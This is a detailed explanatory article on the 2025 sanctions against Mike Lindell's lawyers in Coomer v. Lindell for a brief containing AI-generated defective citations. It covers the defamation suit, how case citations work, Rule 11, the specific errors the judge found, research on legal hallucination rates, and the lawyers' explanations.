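# The fines on Mike Lindell's lawyers for AI-fabricated citations (Coomer v. Lindell)

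## The lawsuit, the lawyers and the rules on citing cases

*Coomer v. Lindell* is a defamation suit about the 2020 US presidential election that went to trial in federal court in Denver in June 2025. On 7 July 2025, three weeks after the verdict, Judge Nina Wang fined two lawyers for the lead defendant, Mike Lindell, $3,000 each over a brief they had filed before the trial. They had used generative AI in preparing the brief, which contained nearly thirty defective citations, some of them to cases that do not exist (The Colorado Sun, 2025). One of the two lawyers received a second fine, of $5,000, in May 2026 for a wrong citation in a later brief. The lawyer attributed that mistake to human error rather than AI, according to *Mike Lindell's Atty Sanctioned Again For False Case Citation* (Keckley, 2026).

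Wang calls a citation "defective" if the case does not exist, or if the lawyer misquotes a real case, attributes it to the wrong court, or cites it for a point it does not support.

### Coomer's suit and the verdict

Eric Coomer is the former director of product strategy and security at Dominion Voting Systems, a Denver company that makes voting equipment (CPR News, *Former Dominion voting manager waits for his days in court*, 2023). He never ran the company, though Latin Times (2025) called him its chief executive in a story about the AI-assisted brief, and Lindell called him "president of Dominion" in one of the broadcasts that Coomer sued over.

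The accusation against Coomer began in November 2020, when Joe Oltmann, a Colorado podcaster, claimed that he had slipped onto a conference call of left-wing protesters before the election and heard someone identified as "Eric, the Dominion guy" assure the others that Donald Trump would not win. Oltmann concluded that the speaker was Coomer. He has never produced a recording, according to CPR News' *Jury finds MyPillow CEO Mike Lindell defamed former executive* (2025), but the story spread widely in right-wing media. Coomer received death threats and left the industry.

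Lindell, the founder and chief executive of the pillow company MyPillow, was among those who repeated it. On 4 April 2022, Coomer, who was already suing Trump's campaign and others, filed a separate suit in Denver's state trial court against Lindell, MyPillow and FrankSpeech, Lindell's online media platform. The defendants moved the case to federal court a month later. The U.S. District Court for the District of Colorado's *Memorandum Opinion and Order* (2024), in which Wang declined to decide the case without a trial, lists Coomer's three claims as defamation, intentional infliction of emotional distress, and civil conspiracy. Coomer sued MyPillow partly because, by his account, the attacks published on FrankSpeech's website often ran next to a sales pitch for MyPillow products. Law & Crime's *Mike proven wrong again* (2025) quotes this allegation from the complaint.

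Coomer's lawyers based their case at trial on ten statements, and on 16 June 2025 the jury found three of them defamatory. Two were Lindell's own, from interviews that aired on FrankSpeech in May 2021 and April 2022. In the first, he called Coomer a traitor and urged him to turn himself in. In the second, two days after Coomer sued, he called Coomer a criminal who belonged behind bars. David Clements, who was not a defendant, made the third statement in August 2021 at Lindell's "Cyber Symposium", an event about supposed election fraud that FrankSpeech streamed live. The jury held FrankSpeech liable for all three statements and Lindell for his own two, so the two counted against Lindell in the table below are also among the three counted against FrankSpeech.

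| Defendant | Defamation | Emotional distress | Conspiracy | Damages |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Lindell | Liable (2 statements) | Not liable | Not liable | $440,500 |
| FrankSpeech | Liable (3 statements) | Liable | Not liable | $1,865,500, including $300,000 punitive |
| MyPillow | Not liable | Not liable | Not liable | None |

The findings on liability come from the *Order on Post-Trial Motions* (U.S. District Court for the District of Colorado, 2026), in which Wang reviewed the verdict forms defendant by defendant. They contradict Law & Crime's report that FrankSpeech took part in a conspiracy. The order also gives the figure of $300,000 for punitive damages, which are meant to punish a defendant and deter others rather than compensate the plaintiff.

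The split of the money between Lindell and FrankSpeech is less certain. It rests on Westword's *Jury Finds MyPillow CEO Mike Lindell Liable for Defamation*, whose two figures add up to $2,306,000. That total agrees with the $2.3 million reported by CPR News and in The Journal's *Jury finds MyPillow founder defamed former employee* (2025). It also suggests that FrankSpeech's share includes the punitive award, because adding the award on top would bring the total to about $2.6 million. *Judge Imposes Sanctions For AI Cites In Lindell Election Case* (2025), from the legal news service Mealey's, puts Lindell's part at $444,500, which differs too little from Westword's figure to change the rounded total. Courthouse News' *Judge denies motion to overturn jury verdict* gives $2.7 million against FrankSpeech alone, which is harder to reconcile with the other reports. Coomer's expert witness estimated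 that repairing his reputation would cost the same amount, so the reporter may have taken the wrong number from Wang's order.

Coomer got a small fraction of the $62.7 million he had asked for, whichever of these figures is used. He then asked Wang to increase the punitive damages against FrankSpeech. Colorado law allows a judge to do this, within a cap, if the defendant behaved badly enough while the case was pending. FrankSpeech responded in the August 2025 brief that led to the $5,000 fine. On 25 March 2026, Wang denied Coomer's request and in the same order refused to overturn the verdict, so the jury's award stood.

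### The judge and the two lawyers

Wang was a magistrate judge, assisting the district judges in Denver's federal court, when President Biden appointed her a district judge there in 2022. Christopher Kachouroff of McSweeney Cynkar & Kachouroff, a member of the Virginia bar, was lead counsel for all three defendants. His co-counsel, Jennifer DeMaster, belongs to the Wisconsin bar. Both signed the February 2025 brief. It also listed two other lawyers, apparently MyPillow's in-house counsel, but Wang noted in the U.S. District Court for the District of Colorado's *Order to Show Cause* (2025) that neither had formally entered the case.

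States license American lawyers. Wang, a judge in Colorado, could fine Kachouroff and DeMaster for what they did in her courtroom, but a judge who thinks a lawyer's licence should be in question makes a bar referral, a report to the body that licenses and disciplines that lawyer. For Kachouroff and DeMaster, those bodies were in Virginia and Wisconsin. While they appeared before Wang, they also had to follow Colorado's rules of professional conduct, which require competence and diligence and forbid a lawyer to make a knowingly false statement of law to a court. Virginia and Wisconsin have corresponding rules.

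### How to read a case citation

American lawyers argue largely from earlier decisions, and they refer to them in a compact code. Here is a real one, which Wang cited in her July 2025 ruling on the fines:

*Hill v. Kansas Gas Serv. Co.*, 323 F.3d 858, 869 (10th Cir. 2003)

The names are the two sides of the case, and the rest of the citation shows where to find the decision. Courts' decisions are published in series of bound volumes, which lawyers call reporters. Vanderbilt University's law library gives the standard order as volume, reporter and page, then court and year in brackets. *Hill* is in volume 323 of the Federal Reporter, third series ("F.3d"), starting at page 858. The second page number, 869, is where the passage the lawyer is relying on appears. The United States Court of Appeals for the Tenth Circuit decided the case in 2003.

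Anyone with a law library or a legal database can therefore check a citation in about a minute by looking up the volume and page. If the case is fabricated, the reader finds nothing there, or the middle of an unrelated decision. But the code is also very easy to imitate. A made-up citation can have plausible names, a volume number in the right range and a sensible year, so a reader can't tell from its form that it is fake.

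The reporter's abbreviation carries information of its own, because each series covers particular courts. Georgetown Law Library's *Case Law Research Guide* sets out the main ones:

- "U.S." is the United States Reports, for the Supreme Court.
- "F.2d" and "F.3d" are the second and third series of the Federal Reporter, for the federal courts of appeals. (The first series, which ran to 1925, mixed in trial-court decisions.)
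- "F. Supp." and "F. Supp. 2d" are the Federal Supplement, for the federal district courts, which are the trial courts. A table from William & Mary Law School adds a third series, "F. Supp. 3d".

Some decisions are never published in a bound volume. Lawyers often cite these by their number in the commercial database Westlaw, such as "2022 WL 3211422", and the reader has to rely on the brackets to tell which court decided the case.

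*Hill* can be compared with *Zerr v. Johnson*, 894 F. Supp. 372, 376 (D. Colo. 1995), which Wang cited in her March 2026 order. The reporter and the brackets agree in *Zerr*, because "F. Supp." means a trial court and "D. Colo." is the federal trial court for Colorado. If a lawyer had written "10th Cir." in those brackets, the citation would have contradicted itself, and another lawyer could have spotted the problem without looking anything up. Wang wrote in the same order that it is "well-understood to any lawyer" that the Federal Supplement is for district courts. A swap between two courts of appeals is harder to catch. The Federal Reporter covers all of them, so "F.3d" is consistent with either "4th Cir." or "10th Cir.", and only someone who opens the case will notice the error.

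Crediting a real case to the wrong court matters because the court determines how much the decision counts. Colorado lies in the Tenth Circuit, one of the regions into which the federal appeals system divides the country. A federal trial judge there must follow the decisions of the Tenth Circuit and the US Supreme Court, which lawyers call binding authority. *Hill* is binding in Denver, and Wang cited it for the rule that courts within the Tenth Circuit are not bound by the case law of other circuits. Other district courts' rulings don't bind her either, as she noted when she looked at what fines other judges had imposed, but she can follow such rulings if she finds them persuasive. A lawyer who labels a trial court's ruling "10th Cir." is therefore telling the judge that she must follow a decision she is free to reject.

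### What a signature certifies

Rule 11 of the Federal Rules of Civil Procedure makes whoever signs the brief responsible for checking all this. Richmond (2025), in *The Deceptively Simple Rule 11 Signature Requirement*, calls it the most prominent of the rules federal judges use to punish lawyers for misconduct in a case, and says lawyers often sign without thinking about what the signature means.

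Under part (b)(2), a lawyer who presents a paper to the court certifies that its legal contentions are "warranted by existing law" or by a nonfrivolous argument for changing the law. This certification is to the best of the lawyer's "knowledge, information, and belief, formed after an inquiry reasonable under the circumstances". Presenting a paper includes signing, filing or "later advocating" it, so a lawyer who argues at a hearing from a brief filed two months earlier certifies it again.

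A lawyer who signs a filing vouches under Rule 11 for having made a reasonable inquiry, not for being right. Lawyers can lose an argument without breaking the rule, and they may openly ask a court to change the law if their argument is not frivolous. Good faith does not replace the inquiry. In *Business Guides v. Chromatic Comm. Enterprises* (1991), the U.S. Supreme Court applied an objective standard, which asks what a reasonable person would have done to check, not whether the signer honestly believed the paper was sound. Citing a case that does not exist fails on any reading of the rule because a fake opinion is not existing law, as a New York federal court wrote in 2023 in a passage Wang quoted.

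The text of Rule 11(b)(2) does not distinguish between briefs written by the lawyer, a junior colleague or a chatbot. In the U.S. District Court for the District of Colorado's *Order* (2025), the July ruling that imposed the $3,000 fines, Wang observed that courts across the country apply Rule 11 to the use of AI, which required no new rule.

### Motions in limine and orders to show cause

The defence filed the February 2025 brief in response to a motion in limine, a pretrial request that the judge keep certain evidence or argument from the jury. These motions are used because some matters are so prejudicial that no instruction from the judge can undo their effect once jurors have heard them, according to the federal courts' glossary, reproduced in Public.Law's *motion in limine*. A party can also use such a motion to have evidence admitted, as Michigan Courts' *Motion in Limine* points out,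 though the usual aim is to exclude it.

Coomer filed his motion on 10 February 2025 and the defence opposed it on 25 February. Among other things, the defence cited cases for admitting evidence about a plaintiff's truthfulness and earlier emotional difficulties. Such evidence could strongly influence a jury in a suit over a man's reputation and distress. In a dispute like this, the judge has to decide what the rules of evidence allow, and the lawyers argue mostly from what other courts have allowed, so a brief that gets its cases wrong loses most of its support.

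A judge begins considering a penalty by issuing an order to show cause. The order describes the conduct that troubles her and requires the lawyer to explain in writing, by a deadline, why she should not impose a sanction. Rule 11 lets her do this without a request from the other side, but she must give notice and a reasonable chance to respond before she sanctions anyone. The order serves as that notice and is not yet a finding against the lawyer.

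Wang issued her order to show cause on 23 April 2025, two days after questioning Kachouroff about the brief at a hearing. She gave the defence until 5 May to say why she should not sanction the two lawyers, Kachouroff's firm and the three defendants, or refer the lawyers for discipline. The lawyers had to explain under oath how the brief was written and say whether their clients had known of and approved the use of AI. They also had to certify that Lindell had personally received a copy of the order.

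## What the February 2025 brief got wrong

The document that prompted Wang's order, *Defendants' Brief in Opposition to Plaintiff's Motion in Limine* (2025), is 17 pages long and cites about 45 different court decisions, some of them several times. Wang went through nearly thirty defective citations with Kachouroff at the April hearing and pointed out at least two more in July, which is far too many to be typing mistakes.

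### What the defence argued

Coomer wanted Wang to keep several kinds of evidence about him from the jury, and Kachouroff and DeMaster wanted the jury to see all of it. Their main argument was that a man who sues over damage to his reputation makes his own character an issue in the case. They wanted to use:

- police body-camera footage from the investigation of a traffic accident in September 2021, to attack Coomer's truthfulness;
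- his statements about Trump and the police, to show that Lindell had some basis for what he said and so lacked "actual malice" (knowing that a statement is false, or not caring whether it is);
- his history of addiction and mental health treatment, as another possible cause of the distress he blamed on the defendants;
- his social media posts and remarks about religion, as evidence of the reputation he already had;
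- a 118-page document titled *Eric Coomer: Pawn, Plant or Perp?*, to show what the defendants had read about him, whether or not it was true.

Salvatore (2025), in *Lindell Says Defamation Jury Should See 118-Page Attack Doc*, reported on the last item the day after the filing and noted that Coomer called the document "hearsay within hearsay".

These arguments are plausible. The Federal Rules of Evidence let lawyers prove a person's specific acts when that person's character is an essential element of a claim or defence. But the rules leave the judge wide discretion, so the lawyers needed earlier decisions in which courts had admitted similar evidence. They cited one for almost every point, usually with a short description in brackets that fitted their argument neatly.

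Coomer's lawyers apparently missed the false citations, and Wang was the one who noticed them. The lawyers' 7 March reply did not mention the citations, as the law firm Constangy pointed out in its blog post *AI hallucinations cause bad trip for lawyers*.

### Nine of the defective citations

Wang named three of the defective citations in the U.S. District Court for the District of Colorado's order to show cause and six more in its July ruling. These nine include every kind of defect on her list, and she considered citing cases that do not exist the most egregious. She addressed most of the other defective citations at the hearing.

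| Type | The brief's version | What Wang found |
|---|---|---|
| Fabricated citation | *Perkins v. Fed. Fruit & Produce Co.*, 945 F.3d 1242 (10th Cir. 2019): admitted evidence of earlier emotional difficulties | No such Tenth Circuit decision. A real *Perkins*, from Colorado's federal trial court, does not support the point |
| Fabricated citation | *Estate of Martinelli v. City & Cty. of Denver*, 2021 WL 4133804 (D. Colo. 2021): admitted social media evidence | No such case |
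| Fabricated citation | *United States v. Hoffman*, 806 F.3d 1288 (10th Cir. 2015): distinguished forbidden from permissible uses of religious beliefs | No such case |
| Misattribution | *Ginter v. Northwestern Mut. Life Ins. Co.*, 576 F. Supp. 627 (D. Colo. 1984) | A real case, from the federal trial court for eastern Kentucky |
| Misattribution | *United States v. Hassan*, 742 F.3d 104 (10th Cir. 2014) | A real case, from the Fourth Circuit |
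| False quotation | *Mata v. City of Farmington* (D.N.M. 2011): unfair prejudice "would affect the jury's ability to weigh the evidence rationally" | A real case, misquoted |
| False quotation | *World Wide Ass'n of Specialty Programs v. Pure* (10th Cir. 2006): "reputation and character are inextricably intertwined" | A real case, which does not contain these words |
| No support for the point | *Perrin v. Anderson* (10th Cir. 1986): courts routinely admit evidence about truthfulness in defamation suits | A civil rights case that mentions defamation only as an example |
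| No support for the point | *United States v. Reaves* (8th Cir. 2011): evidence often serves several purposes and falls under several rules | The opinion discusses only one rule of evidence, and on a different page |

The fabricated citations look like real ones. The citation for *Martinelli*, a case that does not exist, includes a docket number, a Westlaw number and an exact date, 10 September 2021. The lawyers cited the case twice for two different rulings, first for admitting social media posts and later for admitting evidence that might prejudice the jury.

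Wang called the misattribution of *Hassan* to the Tenth Circuit material because a decision from that court would have bound her. The lawyers relied on *Hassan* in two places for the rules on authenticating social media posts. *Ginter* would not have bound her even if a judge on her own court in Colorado had written it, though she might have found it more persuasive than a ruling from Kentucky. The lawyers made the same kind of mistake again in the August 2025 brief.

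*Mata v. City of Farmington* is unrelated to *Mata v. Avianca*, the 2023 New York case about fake citations from ChatGPT. When Wang asked about the quotation, Kachouroff said that he might have paraphrased the case and mistakenly added quotation marks. The false quotation from *Pure* and the fabricated cases make that explanation harder to believe, though it would be believable on its own, since lawyers made the same mistake before AI.

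*Perrin* is the mildest of the nine. In the passage Wang quoted, the Tenth Circuit observed that a plaintiff's reputation for honesty is directly at issue when a defendant has called him dishonest. Kachouroff and DeMaster could fairly have cited the case for that, but they cited it for what courts "routinely" do in defamation suits, which the opinion does not discuss. The errors involving *Perrin*, *Hassan*, *Pure* and *Reaves* all remained in the version that the lawyers later presented as the correct one.

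The brief may contain other errors that neither of Wang's orders mentions. The lawyers cited *Lohrenz v. Donnelly*, a 2003 decision of the federal appeals court in Washington, for "admitting evidence of plaintiff's social media posts". That description is very probably wrong, because Facebook did not open until 2004.

### *Perkins*, piece by piece

The lawyers used *Perkins* to support an important part of their argument on damages. They wrote that the Tenth Circuit had "repeatedly held" that defendants must be free to show other causes for a plaintiff's emotional injuries, and *Perkins* was the first of the two decisions they cited.

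According to the brief's citation, *Perkins* begins on page 1242 of volume 945 of the Federal Reporter, third series. That page is part of *United States ex rel. Alexander Volkhoff, LLC v. Janssen Pharmaceutica N.V.*, which starts on page 1237. The Ninth Circuit decided that case in 2020 under the False Claims Act, a law against defrauding the federal government. As Wang noted, the decision does not discuss emotional difficulties or damages.

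Searching for the name instead turns up a real case between the same parties. Here it is, with the brief's version underneath:

- *Perkins v. Fed. Fruit & Produce Co.*, 945 F. Supp. 2d 1225 (D. Colo. 2013)
- *Perkins v. Fed. Fruit & Produce Co.*, 945 F.3d 1242, 1251 (10th Cir. 2019)

The real decision came from the trial court. An appeal to the Tenth Circuit was dismissed in July 2013, six years before the supposed ruling.

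The two citations are identical up to "945 F." and differ in everything after it. This suggests that a language model started on the real citation and went wrong at the name of the reporter, writing "F.3d" instead of "F. Supp. 2d". The rest of the false citation fits that mistake, since F.3d publishes court of appeals decisions, appeals from Colorado's federal courts go to the Tenth Circuit, and 2019 is about the right year for volume 945. This is an inference from the form of the citation, and nobody has shown how the error actually arose.

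Two fabricated citations in the same lawyers' briefs in a Wisconsin case, which Wang also examined, give the idea some support. One was *Gomez v. City of Chicago*, 2022 WL 3211422, supposedly decided by a federal court in Illinois on 9 August 2022. The Westlaw number belongs to *McKenna v. Verint Americas*, which a federal court in New Jersey decided on the same day. A random number would be unlikely to match the date, so here too part of a real citation seems to have been attached to the wrong name. The other, *Bohannan v. Doe*, had the volume and page number of a Ninth Circuit case but was labeled "7th Cir."

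The false court labels also made cases from elsewhere look local. In the Colorado brief, a Kentucky ruling became a Colorado one and a Fourth Circuit ruling became a Tenth Circuit one. In the Wisconsin briefs, the numbers of California and New Jersey cases appeared with labels from the Seventh Circuit, which includes Wisconsin and Illinois. A language model continuing a text full of local citations could easily produce this pattern. But a lawyer would also most want local authority, so the pattern alone doesn't show whether a person or a program was responsible.

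### How a language model produces a false citation

The process is roughly as follows.

1. Developers train a model on an enormous amount of text, including court opinions and briefs, by having it predict the next fragment over and over. Training leaves behind a large set of numbers that capture patterns in the text. The model does not contain a library of cases that it can open.
2. A lawyer gives the model an argument to write or improve. In legal writing, a phrase like "the Tenth Circuit has repeatedly held" almost always leads to a citation, so a citation is the likely next thing whether or not a suitable case exists.
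3. The model produces the citation a fragment at a time, and each fragment depends on the ones before it. For a landmark like *New York Times v. Sullivan*, the same numbers follow the name in thousands of documents and the model usually reproduces them. For an obscure trial ruling the pattern is weak, and the model fills the gaps with numbers of the right general kind.
4. It then writes the description in brackets. The lawyer's argument is part of the text it is working from and the court's opinion usually isn't, so the description tends to suit the argument.
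5. The false citation is now part of the text that the model continues from, which makes it more likely to come up again.

A language model generates quotation marks and court names the same way it generates the rest of its text. No step checks the result against a real law report unless a developer has connected the model to a search tool.

*HalluHard* (Fan, Delsad and colleagues, 2026), a test of false claims in longer conversations, found that between 3% and 20% of the wrong references in a model's first answer reappeared in later ones. Similar repetition could explain why *Martinelli* appears twice, although a lawyer could also have copied it.

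Fan and colleagues tested models with 350 short questions, some about works of art and research papers that the researchers had made up and some about real but little-known ones. The models were more likely to decline to answer when the item was fictitious, and they did worse on the obscure real ones. The researchers hypothesize that an obscure item leaves some trace in the training data, so an attempt at an answer has some chance of being right. The experiment did not include court cases, but if their explanation is right, models would be expected to have trouble with a case like *Perkins*, a real but minor trial court ruling.

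Models also seem to make more mistakes when they cite court decisions than when they cite statutes. *Expert Evaluation of LLM's Open-Ended Legal Reasoning on the Japanese Bar Exam* (2026) reports that models got 66.9% of their references to precedents wrong, compared with 14.8% of their references to statutes. Those figures are for Japanese law and models that are now old, but American lawyers rely on precedent even more heavily than Japanese lawyers do.

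An AI model given real cases to work from may still cite others. In *Declaration of Christopher Kachouroff* (2025), Kachouroff told Wang that he typically uploads briefs and cases, and that AI then "tends to suggest other cases—some are valid, some are not". A Minnesota lawyer described a similar experience, according to the state court order in *Nuvola v. Wright* (2025). He said he had given an AI program published cases that he had researched himself and expected a brief citing them. The brief cited cases that do not exist, and he had not checked it.

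### Why searching for real documents is only a partial cure

Many AI tools now use retrieval, which means they search a database or the web first and pass the results to the model along with the question. Retrieval helps most with fabricated citations, because the model can copy a real citation from the retrieved text. But the search may return the wrong documents, and the model may add other cases from its training or misstate the ones it was given. *When Citations Mislead?* (2026) treats this last failure, misrepresenting a legal document that the user has supplied, as a separate type of hallucination.

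Fan and colleagues measured the effect of web search on questions about research papers. For OpenAI's GPT-5.2 in its reasoning mode, search cut the rate of wrong references from 28.1% to 6.4%, and the share of claims their sources didn't support fell from 73.8% to 51.6%. In the February 2025 brief, search would probably have prevented most errors like *Hoffman* but left many like *Reaves*.

For legal questions, the researchers give only a combined rate, which counts a claim as false if its source is wrong or does not support it. The questions came mostly from an earlier set for testing legal AI, including bar exam problems, and each conversation ran for three turns. Search did not help GPT-5.2 in reasoning mode, which made false claims 33.5% of the time without it and 35.6% with it, but it lowered Claude Opus 4.5's rate from 44.8% to 33.0%. The researchers chose hard questions, so these rates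 are probably higher than a lawyer would see in routine work. The rates are also approximate, because another AI model did the checking. On a sample of claims about research papers, that model disagreed with human reviewers about 12% of the time on whether a source supported the claim.

In *Who Checks the Citations?*, Liu, Stammbach and Henderson (2026) tested a task closer to what Kachouroff and DeMaster were doing. They gave 92 requests for legal documents to eight successive versions of ChatGPT, each the free default at some point, and checked the roughly 8,000 case citations that resulted against Westlaw and the free database CourtListener. They counted a citation as false only if the case did not exist or its name did not match its number.

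| ChatGPT model | False case citations |
|---|---|
| GPT-3.5 versions | About 25% |
| GPT-4o, mid-2024 | 1.23% |
| GPT-5.1, late 2025 | 6.57% |

The rise at the end is surprising, and may be related to which cases the models cite. GPT-3.5 mostly cited famous decisions, which other courts had typically cited more than 500 times, while later models cited less familiar ones and put more citations into each document. A document with 50 citations would contain, on average, fewer than one false citation at the mid-2024 rate and about three at the late-2025 rate. The February 2025 brief, written between those two releases, has at least three false citations. Most of its nearly thirty defects are either of kinds this count leaves out or not described in Wang's orders.

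OpenAI and Anthropic have since replaced all of these models. Older results were far worse. *Legal Reasoning Is Not Lawyering* (2026) cites a 2024 study in which models gave false answers to between 58% and 88% of questions about federal court cases. It adds that prominent law firms were still filing hallucinated material in April 2026.

Specialist legal tools have had the same problem. Stanford HAI, Stanford University's institute for AI, tested commercial research tools in 2024 and found hallucinations in at least one query in six. In one example, Westlaw's AI-Assisted Research attributed an invented statement to the federal bankruptcy rules. These tools search real legal databases, so they often fail by citing a real source that does not support the answer. The Stanford researchers thought this might be worse than inventing a case, because a genuine citation makes the user trust the rest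 of the answer.

*Legal LLM Hallucination Should Be Evaluated as Failure of Legal Warrant* (2026) similarly proposes testing such tools by asking whether the source entitles a lawyer to make the claim, given the court, the date and the stage of the case. By that standard, *Hassan* fails along with *Perkins*. The Fourth Circuit's opinion is real and deals with the right subject, but it can't support a statement about what the Tenth Circuit has held.

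### What a database check catches

Looking up the volume and page would have exposed *Perkins* and *Hoffman*, and looking up the Westlaw number would have exposed *Martinelli*. *Ginter* and *Hassan* are also easy to catch if the checker confirms the court as well as the case's existence. The form of the citation doesn't reveal the error in either one, because the reporter is consistent with the false court label.

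Catching false quotations also requires searching the opinion for the exact words, a step lawyers often skip. In 2026 a lawyer in a suit over federal layoffs admitted that he had reviewed the cases in an AI-drafted motion "generally to confirm their applicability" without checking the quotations, according to Bloomberg Government's *Lawyers Apologize for Fake AI Quotes in Trump Mass Layoffs Case*. Several "phantom quotations" remained in the motion.

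Readers can catch errors like the *Perrin* and *Reaves* citations only by reading the cases. Damien Charlotin, a researcher who keeps a database of AI hallucinations in court filings, told NPR that a real case cited for something it does not support is harder to spot than a fake case or a fake quotation (*A recent high-profile case of AI hallucination serves as a stark warning*, 2025).

Software can do some of this work. Liu and colleagues planted errors in excerpts from real appeal briefs and gave several AI models search tools to find them. Most of the models caught more than 80% of the nonexistent cases and mismatched names. GPT-5, running in a search system the researchers set up, found the most errors, 84% overall. It caught 95.2% of the altered quotations and 83.2% of the misrepresented rulings, but only 52.8% of the wrong page numbers, and only about 41% of the passages it flagged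 were actually defective. Claude Opus 4.8, running in Anthropic's Claude Code, found only about 63% of the errors, but about 76% of the passages it flagged were defective. Claude scored higher on the researchers' combined measure. The researchers did not test for cases credited to the wrong court, so their results don't show whether the software would have caught *Ginter* or *Hassan*.

A failed search in a free database does not prove a case is fake. In the same test, CourtListener searches for 132 correct citations returned nothing, and one of the weaker models, Gemini 2.5 Flash, wrongly flagged about two-thirds of those citations. Minor rulings with only a Westlaw number are especially likely to be missing. *Martinelli* looks like one of those, so the safe way to check it was on Westlaw, where DeMaster had an account.

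### Which tool was responsible

Nobody has established which AI tool produced the errors. Kachouroff's declaration says he uses Microsoft Word's Copilot, Westlaw's AI, Google's Gemini, X's Grok, Claude, ChatGPT, Perplexity "and others" in his practice, but not which he used on this brief. In *Declaration of Jennifer DeMaster* (2025), DeMaster recalled him saying in February that some of the citations "were likely from AI drafts", but she did not name a program either. In July, Kachouroff told the ABA Journal (*Lawyers for MyPillow CEO sanctioned for fake case citations*) that he had no idea how the citations got in, though there must have been a search in which AI suggested cases.

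Wang wrote that the lawyers had not explained how the fabricated citations could have got into any draft without either generative AI or "gross carelessness by counsel". She did not name a tool. AI is much more likely to be the source, since Kachouroff had told her at the hearing that he wrote a draft and "then we ran it through AI", and careless lawyers working without AI don't usually cite a Tenth Circuit decision that doesn't exist.

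The wrong citation for *Perkins* does not rule out the tools on his list that work mainly by searching, such as Westlaw's AI and Perplexity. A search should have found the real citation, but such tools can also get a citation wrong, and most of the general chatbots can work with or without search. The lawyers may have used several programs, and one of them may have garbled a citation that was correct in Kachouroff's own draft. The prompts and the programs' answers might show where the error came from, but the exhibits that the two lawyers described in their declarations were versions of the brief, emails, a Westlaw report and screenshots of file properties.

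## The lawyers' explanation and how the judge tested it

### The hearing of 21 April 2025

*Calendar for Judge Nina Y. Wang* (U.S. District Court for the District of Colorado, 2025) lists the last conference before the trial for 1:30 p.m. on 21 April. Kachouroff appeared for the defence without DeMaster. Wang had told both sides in October 2024 that she would discuss any pending motions in limine at this conference. Kachouroff said several times that he hadn't known Coomer's motion would come up, and he had no copy of his own brief with him.

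He argued against the motion anyway, at some length. By arguing from the brief, he vouched for it a second time under Rule 11. When he finished, he asked whether Wang wanted him to address anything else, and she turned to the citations.

Wang had him confirm that he and DeMaster had both signed the brief under Rule 11. She then questioned him for about twenty pages of transcript, and his answers shifted. He said that the false quotation from *Mata v. City of Farmington* was not "far off" from the real wording. When she asked how the brief had come to cite *Ginter*, a Kentucky ruling, as a Colorado one, he said that he had delegated the citation checking to someone else, whom he later identified as DeMaster. He agreed that he would be surprised to learn that *Perkins* did not exist. For other citations, he either had no explanation or suggested that the document was a "draft pleading".

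Wang asked only near the end whether generative AI had produced the brief. "Not initially," Kachouroff answered. He said he had written an outline and a draft himself, then run the draft through AI. She asked whether he had checked the citations after that. "I personally did not check it," he said, and that he was responsible for the failure. He also agreed he had understood that using AI did not release him from Rule 11.

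Kachouroff later tried to soften these damaging admissions in a sworn declaration. He wrote that he had been nervous and was sure he had misspoken several times. He also wrote that he had never heard the phrase "generative artificial intelligence" before and just calls it "AI". Wang noted that he had not asked her what the phrase meant. His answer about running the draft through AI also suggests that he understood the question.

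### The order to show cause

In her 23 April order for the U.S. District Court for the District of Colorado, Wang wrote that Kachouroff had declined to explain the errors "despite having every opportunity to do so". The errors were so pervasive that she doubted he had written the first draft himself. She wanted sworn accounts from both lawyers, who faced a possible bar referral, and proof that Lindell had received the order.

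Lindell had good reason to read the order, because he and his companies also faced possible sanctions and would normally have heard about that from the lawyers whose conduct was in question. Wang had another copy sent to Douglas Wardlow, who appeared to be one of MyPillow's in-house lawyers. Kachouroff certified that he had emailed Lindell the order at 9:46 p.m. Eastern time that day and that Lindell had confirmed receiving it. He added that he had never told his clients about the AI tools he uses.

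### The lawyers' account

The lawyers replied on 25 April, ten days before the deadline. In *Response to Show Cause Order and Motion for Leave to Correct Filing*, Kachouroff, Cynkar and DeMaster (2025) asked Wang to drop the matter and let them replace the brief with the "correct" version. The account below comes from their reply and the two declarations.

Kachouroff was on holiday in Mexico with his family from 22 February to 1 March and had a poor internet connection, so he and DeMaster went through the brief by phone while she made the changes on her computer. She ran a citation report on Westlaw on 24 February and emailed it to him. They deleted cases they could not verify, cut some arguments, and left the document overnight for a final review.

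On 25 February Kachouroff tried to file the brief but could not access the case in the court's electronic filing system. DeMaster called the clerk, who told her that Kachouroff had not paid his annual dues and would be locked out for several days even if he paid at once. He found the reminder in his junk mail. DeMaster offered to file the brief instead, though she first had to file a notice that she was joining the case. She then picked the wrong file, which had "FINAL" and "final revisions" in its name, while her edits were in another file whose name ended in "copy". As a result, DeMaster declared, she filed a 17-page draft with "none of our changes, edits, and deletions". Kachouroff said the correct version was about 13 pages.

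Much of this is believable. A Nebraska lawyer gave a similar excuse in another case over false citations, and anyone who has worked on several drafts at once can imagine making the mistake. The court's records support one detail, that DeMaster joined the case on 25 February. Her notice is Document 282, immediately before the brief.

The timing also helps the lawyers. Kachouroff suggested at the hearing, before he had spoken to DeMaster, that the document was a draft, and Wang's order confirms that he did. According to the reply, he had noticed a Westlaw citation in a format he doesn't use. DeMaster says he called her at about 5:40 p.m. Central time, just after leaving the courtroom, and asked her to compare the filed brief with the final version. The lawyers say they drafted a motion to replace the brief within hours, explained the mistake to Coomer's lawyers by phone the next day, and sent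 them the motion on 23 April. If so, they settled on their explanation very early. But Wang had announced at the hearing that she would issue an order to show cause, so they already knew they would need an explanation.

In April, the ABA Journal's *Vacation, mistaken filing led to order to show cause* reported this account but dated the brief to 10 February, the day Coomer filed his motion. Kachouroff had not yet left for Mexico on that date, so the error makes the holiday look irrelevant.

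### Was the questioning unfair?

Kachouroff complained that Wang had ambushed him. He had expected an informal discussion, which he said is the practice in Virginia, but she had questioned him rapidly about a document filed 55 days earlier, which he did not recognise. He wrote that if she had warned him, he would probably have found the errors and withdrawn the brief. He thought she was trying to build a sanctions case against him.

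Few lawyers could account for thirty citations on the spot, so he had some reason to be flustered. But in her July ruling, Wang pointed out that Rule 11 doesn't require a judge to give a warning before issuing an order to show cause. Another federal rule expressly lets judges rule on evidence at a pretrial conference, whether they call it discussion or argument. She had also given him a chance to explain in person before she put anything in a public order. She found the reply "puzzlingly defiant". More importantly, she based her findings mostly on the lawyers' written submissions, which they made after they had time to investigate, so the lack of warning in April can't explain the problems with their later account.

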